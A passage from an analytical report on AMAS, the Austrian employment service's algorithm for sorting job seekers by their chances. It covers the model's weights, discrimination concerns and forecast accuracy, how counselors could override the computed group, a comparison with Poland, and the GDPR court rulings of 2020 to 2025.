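which gives a probability of 68 percent and puts her in the high group. If she has a young child, the model subtracts another 0.15. The table compares her with a man who has the same record.

| | Sum | Short-term probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without a child | 0.90 | 71% | high |
| Woman without a child | 0.76 | 68% | high |
| Woman with a child | 0.61 | 65% | medium |

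The man's child makes no difference because the model counted care duties only for women. In its letter, the AMS explained that care duties had affected only women's employment in the data. According to Marte-Huainigg, the AMS inferred care duties mainly from birth notices and childcare benefit and counted them for 15 years, so a mother whose child was 14 got the same deduction as one with a baby.

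In this example, sex alone does not change the group, but it can when a person's chance is closer to the boundary. In a type 3 region, the man would have a 67 percent chance and be in the high group, while the woman without a child would have a 64 percent chance and be in the medium group.

### People with short records

The published equation applies only to people whose social insurance records cover the previous four years without a gap. Many young people, recent immigrants and people returning to work after a long break have no such record. A gap may mean that someone was out of work, at school or living abroad. Synthesis Forschung therefore made separate models for young people, recent immigrants and other people with fragmented records.

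It also made separate models for twelve points in a person's unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month. With two forecasts, four kinds of record and twelve points in time, there were 96 models in all.

Separate models were a reasonable way to avoid treating every gap in a record as unemployment. But the software showed counselors which characteristics had been especially relevant to a result only for people with complete records. Marte-Huainigg put the share of people without this information at about 30 percent.

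### What the equation left out

The system sorted past job seekers into small subgroups with the same characteristics, according to *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. A new person's probability was the share of their subgroup who had found enough work. The regression equation summarizes these shares, but the system itself did not use it.

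The published equation can be quite close to the system's own estimate. For the engineer in Salzburg, the equation gives 28 percent at the start of his unemployment, and the system showed 25 percent nine months later.

The characteristics allow 81,000 combinations. Marte-Huainigg reports that about 30,500 occurred in the data and only about 7,700 had more than ten cases. The system merged subgroups that were too small by dropping characteristics one at a time, but a subgroup of ten, the smallest that the 2018 model used, still gives a rough estimate. If six of the ten found work, the next person with the same characteristics has a probability of 60 percent and is in the medium group. One more person finding work among the ten would raise that probability to 70 percent and put the next person in the high group.

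The published equation also covered only the boundary between the high and medium groups. Nobody could use it to calculate who had low chances, because that depended on the long-term forecast. In summer 2019, the digital-rights group epicenter.works asked for the weights in all the models. The AMS (2019) replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500. That was a weak reason for withholding the rules that could put someone in the low group, since the AMS had paid about €237,000 to have the model developed. A study described by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) recommended opening the system and its data to outside evaluation and giving job seekers a right to object.

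### What each group could get

Eppel and colleagues and the AMS's letter describe how the AMS planned to concentrate its expensive programs on the medium group:

| Group | Counseling | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| High | little, at the AMS's service desks | job-search training, training at a future workplace and some smaller subsidies |
| Medium | frequent appointments with AMS counselors | everything, including training, course subsidies, wage subsidies and temporary jobs in public or non-profit organizations |
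| Low | from the AMS or an outside center, at the person's choice | mainly the outside center's own services, such as group counseling, workshops and help with health problems |

The AMS denied that it was giving up on the low group. In its letter, it promised that the outside centers would look after people at least twice as intensively as its own counselors did. But the centers were cheaper than the programs they were meant to replace, and workshops are a poor substitute for subsidized jobs when people need work.

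Programs for particular groups, such as disabled people and the over-50s, were an exception. They would remain open whatever a person's chances, and part of the budget was reserved for them. Older people were more likely than others to be in the low group, so this could have protected many people in that group.

Suppose the warehouse worker with a bad back had a steady job before he became unemployed, lives in a region of type 5, and the AMS counts warehouse work as a service. If his file mentions his back, his sum at the start of unemployment would have been 0.10 − 0.70 − 0.67 − 0.82 = −2.09, which gives a short-term probability of 11 percent. After more than two years without work, he would probably be in the low group. AMS course subsidies could pay for equipment licenses, but the plan reserved the subsidies mainly for the medium group. He might still get his forklift course because he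 is over 50, an exception he did not have in Poland.

The AMS also changed the targets for its offices. Marte-Huainigg's slides for 2020 show that the target for successful training covered only the medium group, and that the measure of how well programs worked left out the low group. Both used the group the model had computed, even if a counselor had chosen a different one. So an office could help someone in the low group find work without improving its result on either measure.

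### Whether the medium group gained more from programs

The plan assumed that expensive programs helped the medium group more than the low group. Zezulka and Genin objected that nobody had shown this. Eppel and colleagues tested this assumption by reconstructing the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, when the AMS was still assigning programs without the model. In their reconstruction, 28 percent of the unemployed had low chances, 59 percent medium and 13 percent high.

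Researchers matched each program participant with up to four similar people who had not taken part, and compared their employment over the next five years. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in public or non-profit organizations helped people in the low group more than those in the medium group. Courses did not consistently help either group more. Training that the AMS bought from outside providers was the only program for which the results suggested that moving places to the medium group might bring some gain.

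These results contradict the main reason for the plan. Someone with poor prospects may gain a lot from a subsidized job because they are unlikely to find other work, while someone with medium prospects may soon find work anyway. Eppel and colleagues recommend keeping the focus on the most disadvantaged, for reasons of efficiency and fairness.

Their study has two limitations. They had to lower the boundary of the high group from 66 to 55 percent and raise the boundary of the low group from 25 to 30 percent to get groups like the AMS's. Matching also cannot remove differences missing from the records, such as motivation. But the records covered 15 years of each person's working life, and the difference for subsidized jobs was clear. The AMS had no comparable evidence for its own view.

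### How often the forecasts were right

Holl and colleagues checked the model's forecasts against what later happened. For each group, they report the share of forecasts that came true. These are some of their figures:

| Cases | Number | In the low group | Of these, correct | In the high group | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, at the start | 440,000 | 4% | 85% | 32% | 80% |
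| Men | 270,000 | 3% | 85% | 39% | 80% |
| Women | 170,000 | 5% | 84% | 21% | 80% |
| Complete records, after 12 months | 50,000 | 45% | 88% | – | – |
| Complete records, after 24 months | 15,000 | 65% | 91% | – | – |
| Migration background, after 6 months | 25,000 | 31% | 83% | – | – |
| Vienna, fragmented records, at the start | 8,000 | 29% | 89% | under 1% | 80% |

Of the 440,000 new cases with complete records, about 141,000 were in the high group. If one forecast in five was wrong, some 28,000 of these people did not find three months' work within the next seven months. They would have received little help during that time, although the AMS recalculated everyone's chances each month and could have moved them to the medium group.

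About 17,600 of the new cases were in the low group, and the forecast was wrong for some 2,600 of them, who worked for at least six months in the next two years. They found this work before AMAS, when they could still get the usual programs. Under the new plan, some of them might not have found work, and the forecast would then have appeared correct.

The AMS often cited these rates of 80 and 85 percent, but they are high partly because of where it set the group boundaries. Everyone in the low group had an estimated probability of success below 25 percent, so if the estimates were accurate on average, more than 75 percent of the forecasts for this group had to be correct. Under the same condition, the high group's boundary of 66 percent guaranteed that about two-thirds or more of its forecasts would be correct. In its letter, the AMS acknowledges that it chose the boundaries to reach this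 level of accuracy.

The medium group had no such rate because the AMS did not predict whether its members would find work. This group contained nearly two-thirds of new cases with complete records. The quoted rates therefore apply only to the cases that were easiest to predict, and the AMS said that accuracy fell steadily toward the middle of the range.

### Whether the model discriminated against women

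The published equation showed that the model subtracted points for being a woman, being over 50 or having a non-EU passport. Researchers, journalists and privacy groups objected that the model would carry past discrimination into future decisions. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen. If employers have turned a group away, fewer of its members found work, and a model based on those outcomes lowers the forecast for later members. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) presents the system as a way of putting austerity into practice.

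The AMS told epicenter.works that prejudices in the labor market also showed up in the system, and argued that leaving them out would make the forecasts wrong. Its example was a 52-year-old man who could no longer work in his academic profession because of illness. It said that without data on his age and health, the model would give him excellent chances, and he would hardly feel that the AMS was taking him seriously.

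This is a good argument for including such characteristics, because a forecast that left out the effects of discrimination would understate how much help people who face it need. But an accurate forecast does not justify giving someone less help, so the fairness of the system depends mostly on how the AMS used the forecast.

For many women, a lower forecast would have brought more help. The figures from Holl and colleagues imply that 74 percent of women with complete records started in the medium group, compared with 58 percent of men. The mother in the earlier example could apply for every program because the model had subtracted 0.15 for her child, whereas a father with the same record could not. The AMS said that its special programs for women would continue. Marte-Huainigg's slides mention an extra 3.5 percentage points of the budget for women but don't give the baseline. The AMS was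 more cautious in its letter, because the minister had changed the targets and women would no longer necessarily receive half of the support.

The same deduction could harm a woman near the lower boundary by moving her from the medium group to the low group. At the start of unemployment, 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men were in the low group. The AMS replied that the weights changed over time, and that women who had been unemployed long enough had better chances than comparable men. It said women were therefore underrepresented in the low group as a whole.

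Older people and refugees had a stronger complaint than women did. The AMS acknowledged that both groups were overrepresented in the low group. The weight for being over 50 was five times the weight for being a woman. People over 50 kept their own programs, but refugees lost theirs because the minister no longer treated them as a priority group.

Removing sex and citizenship from the model would not have solved the problem. People whom employers repeatedly reject spend less time in work, and the published equation subtracts 0.74 for that alone. Kern and colleagues also cite research on the Flemish system in which more accurate models discriminated more against minority groups.

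### A test on young people in Vienna

The social ministry (BMASGK) promised in a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, that outside researchers would observe the system's introduction and report on it regularly. The AMS never introduced the system nationwide, so researchers have had to work with reconstructions.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, were the first to test the model's fairness on real people. They used a survey of 678 job seekers under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014, linked to official employment records. They calculated each person's short-term chances with the weights that the AMS published for young people in 2020, and checked who had found work.

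The model was right for 67 percent of the young people in the test sample. Predicting that none of them would find enough work would have been right for about 66 percent, because only about a third did. Half of those the model put in the high group did not find enough work, although the AMS's documentation put the share at 27 percent. The model also failed to put 85 percent of those who did find enough work in the high group, and the AMS would have kept offering them all its programs.

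The results imply that, in this small sample, the model put only about 20 of some 200 test cases in the high group, so the first of these error rates depends on about ten people. Achterhold and colleagues got similar results with the full sample, where the high group would have had about 70 members. With a group that size, an error rate of 50 percent instead of 27 is unlikely to be due to chance.

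The errors also differed by sex, though not as most critics had expected. In the model for young people, being a woman adds 0.20 to the sum, while having care duties subtracts 1.05. In the survey, the share who found work was nine percentage points higher among young women than among young men, but the model exaggerated this difference. The published figures imply that it put about 21 percent of the women and fewer than 2 percent of the men in the high group. Among those who went on to find too little work, women were therefore 19 percentage points more likely than men to lose access to programs.

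The main equation suggests the opposite. It put 39 percent of men and 21 percent of women in the high group, and forecasts for that group were wrong equally often for both sexes. Of every 1,000 new job seekers of each sex, it would have wrongly placed about 78 men and 42 women in the high group. Whether the model favored men or women therefore depended on their age, their records and the kind of mistake considered, so no one could tell from the single minus sign that started the dispute.

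Achterhold and colleagues also tried to correct the model. One method adjusted the model's results separately for men and women and almost eliminated the difference in errors between them. Overall accuracy fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the share of correct forecasts in the high group fell from 50 to 38 percent. As a result, a larger share of the people who lost access to programs would have needed them.

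The reconstruction was not exact, since the survey had to supply the information on health and children. A better test would need the AMS's own results for all age groups, but the AMS has deleted them.

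## The final say promised to Austrian counselors

The AMS called the computed group a "second opinion" and told its counselors that their own judgment counted for more. An internal guideline, a conversation script and a set of training slides explain how this was supposed to work. There is far less evidence of what counselors did, because the AMS ran only a trial and later deleted the data.

### Two entries for each person

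The estimate appeared in counselors' regular software, usually by the day after a person registered. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides from March 2020, the counselor saw the two percentages, the computed group and, for most people, a short text naming characteristics that stood out. She could also enter a different group and give her reasons.

A counselor could not change the calculation itself. Her choice of group was saved as an additional entry, and the computed group stayed on file. According to PPC Land's account of the 2025 ruling, the system could not overwrite her choice. Otherwise, she might have had to enter it again every month, when the AMS recalculated everyone's chances.

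Counselors could still affect the estimate through the facts they recorded, such as a person's education, last occupation, health limitations and job offers. Marte-Huainigg warned staff that wrong entries, such as a job offer that had lapsed, could distort the forecast in either direction. Corrections did not affect the estimate until the next monthly calculation. Someone else could check most of the recorded facts, so they left less room for interpretation than the Polish questions about motives.

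The group and the percentages shown on the screen did not always match. While someone attended a training course, the AMS froze their group but kept recalculating the percentages. A woman whose chances had fallen into the low group's range could therefore still be in the medium group. The software displayed a note explaining this.

### What counselors were to say

The guideline required counselors to talk to each job seeker about their wishes, their work history, the causes of their unemployment and their chances on the labor market. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof describes the estimate as a starting point for the counselor and job seeker to work out the job seeker's strengths and obstacles. They would then settle on a plan.

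The AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a four-page script from December 2019, gave counselors answers to questions job seekers might ask. Counselors were to reply honestly, avoid abbreviations and discuss the person's opportunities rather than groups and percentages. They could hand over a printout of the result and name the two characteristics that had affected it most, if the system had identified any. If someone wanted the estimate deleted, the counselor was to explain that the AMS needed it for its legal duties.

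Two of the suggested answers are hard to reconcile. If a job seeker asked why the counselor rated his chances as she did, she was to say that the rating came from a probability calculation, not her personal assessment. If he asked whether his group could change, she was to say that her assessment always counted more than the computer's. Because the second answer made her responsible for a disappointing result, a counselor who wanted to avoid an argument had a reason to give only the first, which let her distance herself from the result.

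Still, under the script, a job seeker who thought the estimate was wrong could say so, discuss it, and possibly have it changed. Few job seekers in Poland could have started such a discussion.

### When the job seeker disagreed

If a job seeker expressly disagreed with the counselor about his chances, the guideline required her to note the disagreement in the support agreement, the document that set out the agreed plan. According to PPC Land, she also had to explain her reasoning to him.

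The rules were less strict when the counselor disagreed with the computer. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, counselors could change the group "and also give reasons," and according to the AMS script, they could document a different result. Neither source describes giving reasons as compulsory.

Accepting an estimate could therefore mean more paperwork than changing it. Suppose the model puts the 54-year-old warehouse worker in the low group. If his counselor agrees and he objects, she has to record his objection. If she moves him to the medium group because a local firm wants someone with a forklift license, he probably has nothing to object to. In Poland, by contrast, counselors had to write something only when they changed a result. But the Austrian rule would not have helped a man who accepted the low group without objecting.

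If a job seeker and the regional office cannot agree on a plan, the office sets it alone, according to the government's explanatory notes to the employment service law, as quoted by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. The law gives nobody a right to a particular plan or program. PPC Land reports that each office had an ombudsman to whom job seekers could complain about their assessment.

### Limits on the final say

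The social ministry promised in its leaflet that the counselor always decided which group a person was in (BMASGK). According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, however, counselors could not overrule the AMS's fixed rules for young people and people with a firm job offer. These exceptions were fairly harmless, since the rules for young people protected their access to programs and a counselor could remove a job offer that no longer existed.

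A more serious exception was the "perspective check" that the AMS planned to offer people at risk of falling into the low group. An outside provider would examine their options and propose concrete steps. According to one slide, the counselor's decision did not hold if this check reached a different result. The check could help a job seeker whose counselor had given up on him, but it could also overturn a counselor's decision to keep someone in the medium group. A later slide in the same set mentions only the fixed rules as an exception, so staff may have been unsure who decided in such cases.

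If the first slide was right, counselors had the least authority over people near the boundary of the low group. These were the people for whom changing groups would have mattered most.

### The trial

The trial began in November 2018, according to *When algorithms divide people* (2019), a news item from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The AMS first planned to introduce the system nationwide in 2020. Marte-Huainigg's slides give July 1 as the starting date, with training in the months before. The AMS later moved the date to January 1, 2021.

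PPC Land calls the trial voluntary. If counselors could choose whether to use the estimates, those who did were probably more interested in them than their colleagues were. Their behavior might not have predicted what the others would do once the system became compulsory.

The AMS appears to have published no figures on how often counselors in the trial disagreed with an estimate or changed a group. The main accounts of the trial do not name the participating offices or give the number of counselors. In its letter of August 2019, the AMS put the cost of preparing, installing and testing the system at about €360,000 a year but gave no override rate. PPC Land mentions that offices monitored counselors' changes but reports no results.

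This is the main gap in the Austrian evidence, and the AMS could have filled it with little effort. It had both the computed group and the counselor's choice, so it only needed to count the cases in which they differed. It could then have checked whether the people counselors had moved out of the low group found work. For the first people in the trial, the seven months of the short-term forecast had passed by summer 2019, and the two years of the long-term forecast ended in November 2020.

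By then the AMS had probably lost the chance. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the agency had to delete all data related to AMAS in 2020. PPC Land writes that the AMS continued the voluntary trial while waiting for the courts, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion.

Outside research did not close the gap either. In March 2020, sixteen months after the trial began, Marte-Huainigg still listed the research meant to accompany the system's introduction as in preparation. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* analyzes documents from December 2017 to August 2019, including technical papers, policy documents and reports by oversight bodies. These are good evidence of what the AMS intended, but they cannot show how counselors behaved in meetings with job seekers. According to the ÖAW summary, the institute's longer study,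 published in 2020, concluded that the system had far-reaching consequences for job seekers, AMS staff and the organization.

### How a second opinion can become the first

The 2020 study also warned that the estimate might become the first opinion in practice. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, repeats this warning. The paper reports on an online workshop held in May 2020 with 37 researchers, developers, officials and campaigners.

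The estimate could plausibly have influenced counselors' own judgment, because it was usually in the file a day after registration and most counselors would have seen it before they formed a view. A counselor who has just read that a man's chances are low may ask about his back but forget to ask whether he knows of any openings, and then honestly report that the interview confirmed the estimate.

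The aim of saving time was another reason for concern. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, one aim of the system was to give counselors an accurate assessment in the shortest time so that they could handle more cases. Marte-Huainigg told staff that it would help them clarify a person's situation quickly. But a counselor saves time only if she relies on the estimate. If she assesses the person from scratch and then compares her conclusion with the estimate, she has more work to do. The data protection authority similarly argued in court that shorter consultations could lead counselors to adopt the computed value routinely.

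Counselors also had little information with which to check an estimate. Delobelle and colleagues write that counselors received a single score with very limited explanation, whereas the Dutch system gave its users more information. This slightly understates what the Austrian screen showed, since the slides describe two percentages and often a text. But the text was a weak basis for disagreement, because learning that age and health had been relevant would not tell a counselor whether the warehouse worker's forecast was wrong.

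Delobelle and colleagues report that one stated goal of the system was to standardize the distribution of funding and so avoid arbitrary decisions. They see a contradiction in presenting the system as more neutral and accurate than counselors while relying on those counselors to correct it. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, the dispute over discrimination had overshadowed older complaints about "arbitrary" counselors. Staff who remembered those complaints may have hesitated to trust their own impression over a calculation.

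Overriding an estimate did not improve the office's results, because the 2020 targets counted only the group the algorithm had computed. Counselors may not have had to give reasons for changing a job seeker's group, but the change left a record that their managers could find.

Training could counter some of these pressures. In *AMS Algorithm on trial*, Allhutter, Fischer and Mager (2020) called for specific training in using algorithms and for full transparency about their effects. The AMS did train its staff. Marte-Huainigg told them to use the system reflectively and stressed that its output was not a statement about the individual. Her slides explain the model at length but give no example of when a counselor should change the group. PPC Land reports that the training did mention things the model missed, such as the details of a person's qualifications.

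Delobelle and colleagues point to Poland, where counselors accepted nearly every profile. The critics' argument is convincing as a warning, but the Polish counselors worked under different rules, and nobody has shown that Austrian counselors accepted profiles as readily.

### The AMS's reply

The AMS answered that the model was only one part of the assessment. In its 2019 letter, it described the counselor's task as comparing the computed value with her own impression of the person. She was to consider motivation, informal skills, and professional and private contacts, none of which were in the model. For example, she could learn about the warehouse worker's lead at a local firm, which the model could not take into account.

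The AMS went further and claimed that the model, combined with the counselor's checks and corrections, "certainly" gave the best results. It offered no figures, and the claim is not obviously true. Suppose the model puts 1,000 people in the low group and is right about 850 of them. Counselors then move 100 of the 1,000 to the medium group because they expect these people to find enough work. If they choose the 100 at random, about 85 will not find enough work, and the number of correct judgments falls from 850 to 780. To do better than the model, counselors must be right about more than half of the people they move, although only 15 percent of the low group will find enough work.

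A knowledgeable counselor might manage this, especially if she changed only a few clear cases. Counselors could also make the forecasts less accurate and still improve the distribution of help, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Someone wrongly moved to the medium group gets access to more help than the plan intended for him, while someone whose estimate is wrongly low can miss out on a useful course.

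Some errors were better corrected in the model than by counselors. Marte-Huainigg's slides have the note "Corona?" next to the forecast of 7.5 percent unemployment for 2020. The model had learned from earlier years, though the 2020 version included an adjustment for the state of the economy. A counselor would soon have known that a cook's good work record meant little while hotels were closed. But the same was true of thousands of other cooks, and counselors would have had to change each cook's group by hand.

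The AMS could also cite its controls. PPC Land reports that each regional office had an "AMAS representative," whom counselors could ask to check a result that looked implausible. Offices also tracked counselors' changes so that managers could intervene if someone routinely accepted the estimates. Tracking changes for this purpose is sensible, but a counselor who never changes anything may simply agree with the results, and one who knew that her manager was looking for changes could easily make a few for appearances.

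### The Polish and Austrian procedures compared

The Austrian column of this table describes the rules and plans, since there is no record of regular use.

| | Poland | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| When the result appeared | after the counselor had entered sixteen answers in the interview | usually the day after registration |
| How the counselor changed it | replaced the computed profile | entered her own group alongside the computed one |
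| Reasons for a change | compulsory | possible, but not clearly compulsory |
| Paperwork for accepting the result | none | a note if the job seeker expressly disagreed |
| Who could see a change | the ministry, which could inspect the reasons | the office, which tracked changes |
| What the software or managers watched for | software warned that it registered every change | managers looked for routine acceptance |
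| What the job seeker learned | sometimes not even that a profile existed | the estimate, with a printout if wanted |
| Where the job seeker could object | no appeal against the profile | in the interview or to the office's ombudsman |
| Time needed | brief justification in an interview of about five minutes | no published figures |

On paper, the Austrian procedure was clearly better. A Polish counselor who accepted a bad profile could expect no questions from the job seeker or from her own manager. An Austrian counselor had to discuss the estimate with the job seeker, and her office was supposed to notice if she accepted every estimate. But the monitoring could have had the same effect as the Polish warning if managers had used the same records to ask why a counselor made so many changes.

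Both procedures kept the computed group unless a counselor changed it. The AMS could instead have hidden the estimate until counselors had entered their own, and the Polish ministry could have done the same in its pilot offices. The computed estimate would then have been a second opinion in the ordinary sense. But this would have taken more of the counselors' time, which the system was supposed to save.

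Changing a job seeker's group mattered less in Austria than in Poland. PPC Land writes that people in the low group could use 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but not expensive specialized training. The figure presumably counts types of support rather than money, because the AMS planned to spend most on the medium group. A Polish counselor needed an override to get the warehouse worker his forklift course, but an Austrian counselor might not have needed one.

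Although the algorithm is no longer used, the current AMS guideline, *BRL Kernprozess Arbeitskräfte unterstützen* (2025), still tells counselors to discuss labor-market chances with job seekers and look for solutions together. New clients have a "chances interview," and a later interview reviews how their search has gone. The guideline provides for a "collegial reflection talk" before that review, so the second opinion may now come from another counselor.

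## The Austrian rulings on who really decided, 2020 to 2025

The AMS told its counselors that they had the final say on a job seeker's group. Between 2020 and 2025, Austria's data protection authority and two courts issued four decisions on whether this was enough to keep AMAS outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. They also had to decide whether the law allowed the AMS to use job seekers' data for profiling at all. The two questions are separate because an agency may be allowed to analyze a person's data without being allowed to let a computer decide what help that person gets.

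| Decision | Did the law allow this use of the data? | Was AMAS a solely automated decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, August 2020 | no | yes | ban from January 1, 2021 |
| Federal Administrative Court, December 18, 2020 | yes | no, because counselors had the final say | ban lifted |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof, December 21, 2023 | yes | open, because facts were missing | case sent back |
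| Federal Administrative Court, September 1, 2025 | already settled | no, because counselors had a real part in the decision | ban lifted again |

### A ban on two grounds

The authority opened its review on its own initiative in March 2020. According to PPC Land, the AMS sent it detailed documentation on August 11. The authority banned the system on August 16 according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, or August 19 according to VOL.AT. The ban was to take effect on January 1, 2021, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then, so parliament had about four months to create one.

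The first ground was the missing legal basis. Austria's data protection act lets a public authority interfere with people's data only if a statute authorizes this precisely enough. The AMS relied on provisions that set out its goals and required it to work economically. The data protection authority held that these gave the AMS tasks but no permission to profile anyone. The authority argued that profiling creates "informational added value." For example, the 54-year-old warehouse worker's file already contained his age and his bad back, and profiling added an estimated 11 percent chance of finding a job. In the authority's view, a statute had to expressly mention producing such new information.

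The second ground was Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counselors, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS itself, so nobody outside could check whether it followed them. The authority also could not rule out that some individual decisions would rest on the computed result alone.

The objection about individual cases relies on too strict a standard. No agency can guarantee that a counselor will never accept a result without thinking, and if that possibility were enough to require a statute, almost any score shown to an official would need one. The objection about the guidelines is stronger, because the AMS had written them and could rewrite them.

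### The first reversal

The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban two weeks before it was due to start. The court cited a provision in the employment service act that lists the kinds of data the AMS may process when its tasks require them. The model also used health data, for which the GDPR requires a substantial public interest, and the court had no doubt that a well-functioning labor market was one.

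The court rejected the argument about added value. It saw no difference that mattered for data protection, because a counselor who judges someone's chances from the same file also weighs the facts and arrives at something new. The comparison is fair up to a point, since counselors also judge new clients by what happened to earlier ones. But counselors do not normally record their impressions in a person's file as two percentages that a computer recalculates every month.

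The court read "solely" in Article 22 literally, so the article covered only decisions made without any human involvement. It found that the estimate was only one of the counselor's sources of information. The court also disagreed with the authority about the guidelines, because the employment service act makes them binding on every part of the AMS.

The authority had warned that short consultations would lead counselors to adopt the estimates routinely. The court replied that this confused two issues. Its task was to judge whether the processing itself was lawful, while the question of whether the AMS prevented improper use by its staff belonged in other proceedings. It added that the authority itself had accepted the AMS's internal safeguards as adequate.

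This was the weakest part of the ruling. Accepting an estimate was not improper use, since the AMS expected most estimates in the high and low groups to be right. A counselor could have discussed the estimate with every client, accepted it every time, and still followed the guideline. If most counselors had done so, the model would have sorted Austria's job seekers without anyone breaking a rule.

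The court allowed an appeal because Austria's highest courts had not yet ruled on profiling under the GDPR, and the authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide a German case about credit scores, and quoted that ruling at length in its judgment. SCHUFA, a credit bureau, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a loan, and sends the score to banks. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in nearly all cases. It asked whether SCHUFA was making an automated decision, even though the bank decided whether to lend.

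On December 7, 2023, the EU court answered that it was, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court took them in turn:

- There must be a decision. The court gave this word a broad meaning that includes calculating a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation met this condition, whatever people at the bank did afterwards.
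- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. A score has such effects if it largely determines whether a person gets a loan.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the customer could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The bank would have to answer for the refusal, but it generally could not explain the score either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

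Before this judgment, a court could stop once it found a human at the end of the process. Now it has to ask what determines the outcome. The warehouse worker's counselor might read that he has low chances, talk to him for ten minutes and confirm the low group. By the reasoning of December 2020, a human made that decision, so Article 22 did not apply. Under the "draws strongly" test, a court must find out how much her decision depended on the estimate. The estimate was decisive if she would otherwise have put him in the medium group because a local firm wanted him, but not if she would have reached the same view from his age, his back and his two years without work.

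The EU court set no threshold. Refusal in nearly all cases was clearly enough, but courts still have to decide how to treat a score that determines the outcome in six cases in ten.

A score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. For the AMS, the only exception in question was a law that permitted such decisions and protected the people concerned. According to the EU court, the required safeguards include sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a right to contest the decision. AMAS also used health data, and decisions that use such data must meet further conditions.

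Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, count transparency and procedural fairness among the rights at risk in the AMAS case. If Article 22 had applied, a law would have had to protect both before the AMS could use the system. That law would also have had to address discrimination, the complaint that made AMAS famous but decided none of the four rulings.

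### Permission to use the data

In its judgment of December 21, 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof first considered the use of data and ruled for the AMS on that issue.

The judges first considered what kind of power the AMS was using. Austria's strict rule on statutory authorization applies when a public body exercises official power, as the AMS does when it grants or refuses unemployment benefit. By contrast, the law describes counseling as a service anyone can use, gives nobody a right to a particular program, and does not let the AMS cut benefits merely because of what a support plan contains. The authority argued that counseling could not be separated from unemployment insurance. The AMS replied that it used the estimates only to choose support and that they did not affect which jobs it offered people. The judges held that being related in subject matter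 to unemployment insurance did not make counseling an exercise of official power, so the strict rule did not apply.

That left the general conditions of the GDPR, which require a law to describe the public task clearly, but not every calculation an agency makes to carry it out. The employment service act listed the data and defined the tasks, and the judges thought job seekers could foresee that the AMS would use such data to assess their chances. The Polish statute had failed on a similar point, because it left the list of data to a minister. The Austrian judges also noted that the only health data the AMS processed concerned limits on a person's ability to work.

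How much a job seeker could have foreseen is debatable. A person who tells the AMS about a bad back expects it not to suggest heavy jobs, but may not expect a deduction of 0.67 in an equation. Still, this objection applies to nearly all statistical work in public agencies, and a statute that described each model would soon be out of date.

The finding that counseling was a service helped the AMS, but it also shows why Article 22 mattered so much to job seekers. A job seeker who is refused a course he has no right to will have difficulty challenging the refusal in court. Article 22 does not require the loss of a legal right, because a "similarly significant" effect is enough.

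### What the 2023 judgment said about automation

Summaries of the judgment conflict. *Austria* (2024), a newsletter item from the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), reported that the court had "confirmed" that the AMS's use of the algorithm was automated decision-making. Eurofound correctly writes that the court overturned the earlier ruling and called for a fresh review.

Some passages are easy to mistake for a verdict. The judges wrote that the counselor's final say did not prevent AMAS from being an automated decision, since the bank had the final say in the SCHUFA case too. They also wrote that instructions and training might show that a person's group did not depend solely on the estimate, but that these did not rule out the estimate being decisive.

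In both passages, the judges rejected an argument in the AMS's favor without deciding the case against it. They held that an estimate like the one from AMAS "can" be a decision, and is one if it largely determines the person's group and so affects them significantly. They could not say whether it did, because the lower court, relying on its narrow reading of Article 22, had never established exactly how the AMS meant counselors to use the estimate, or which other factors counted and how much. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's ruling because of these gaps and told that court to hold a hearing where both sides could add facts.

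The judges held that if the estimate turned out to be decisive, the AMS would need a law that permitted automated decisions, and they found no suitable provision in the employment service act. They left open whether a provision elsewhere might be enough, since the GDPR does not always require an act of parliament. But the AMS's best hope was now to prove that counselors really made the decisions.

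The judges also did not decide whether the effects were significant, although the lack of case law on this question was one reason they had accepted the appeal. The AMS had a reasonable argument that the effects were minor, because people in the low group could still use most kinds of support. But the plan excluded them from expensive specialized training, and the effect would hardly have been minor for someone who needed it.

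The judges applied the SCHUFA test to the AMS without discussing an obvious difference between the cases. The EU court had wanted to close a gap in legal protection that arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it. The AMS did both, so a job seeker knew whom to ask, and a lawyer could have argued that the test did not fit. Still, the judges were probably right to apply it, because an agency could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. A decisive score also affects the warehouse worker in the same way whether the AMS or another company calculates it.

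### The evidence in 2025

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on September 1, 2025. This time it could not rely on the existence of a human decision alone. According to PPC Land, the court found that the counselors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature." Counselors were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the estimate, which presumably means they had to whenever their own assessment differed.

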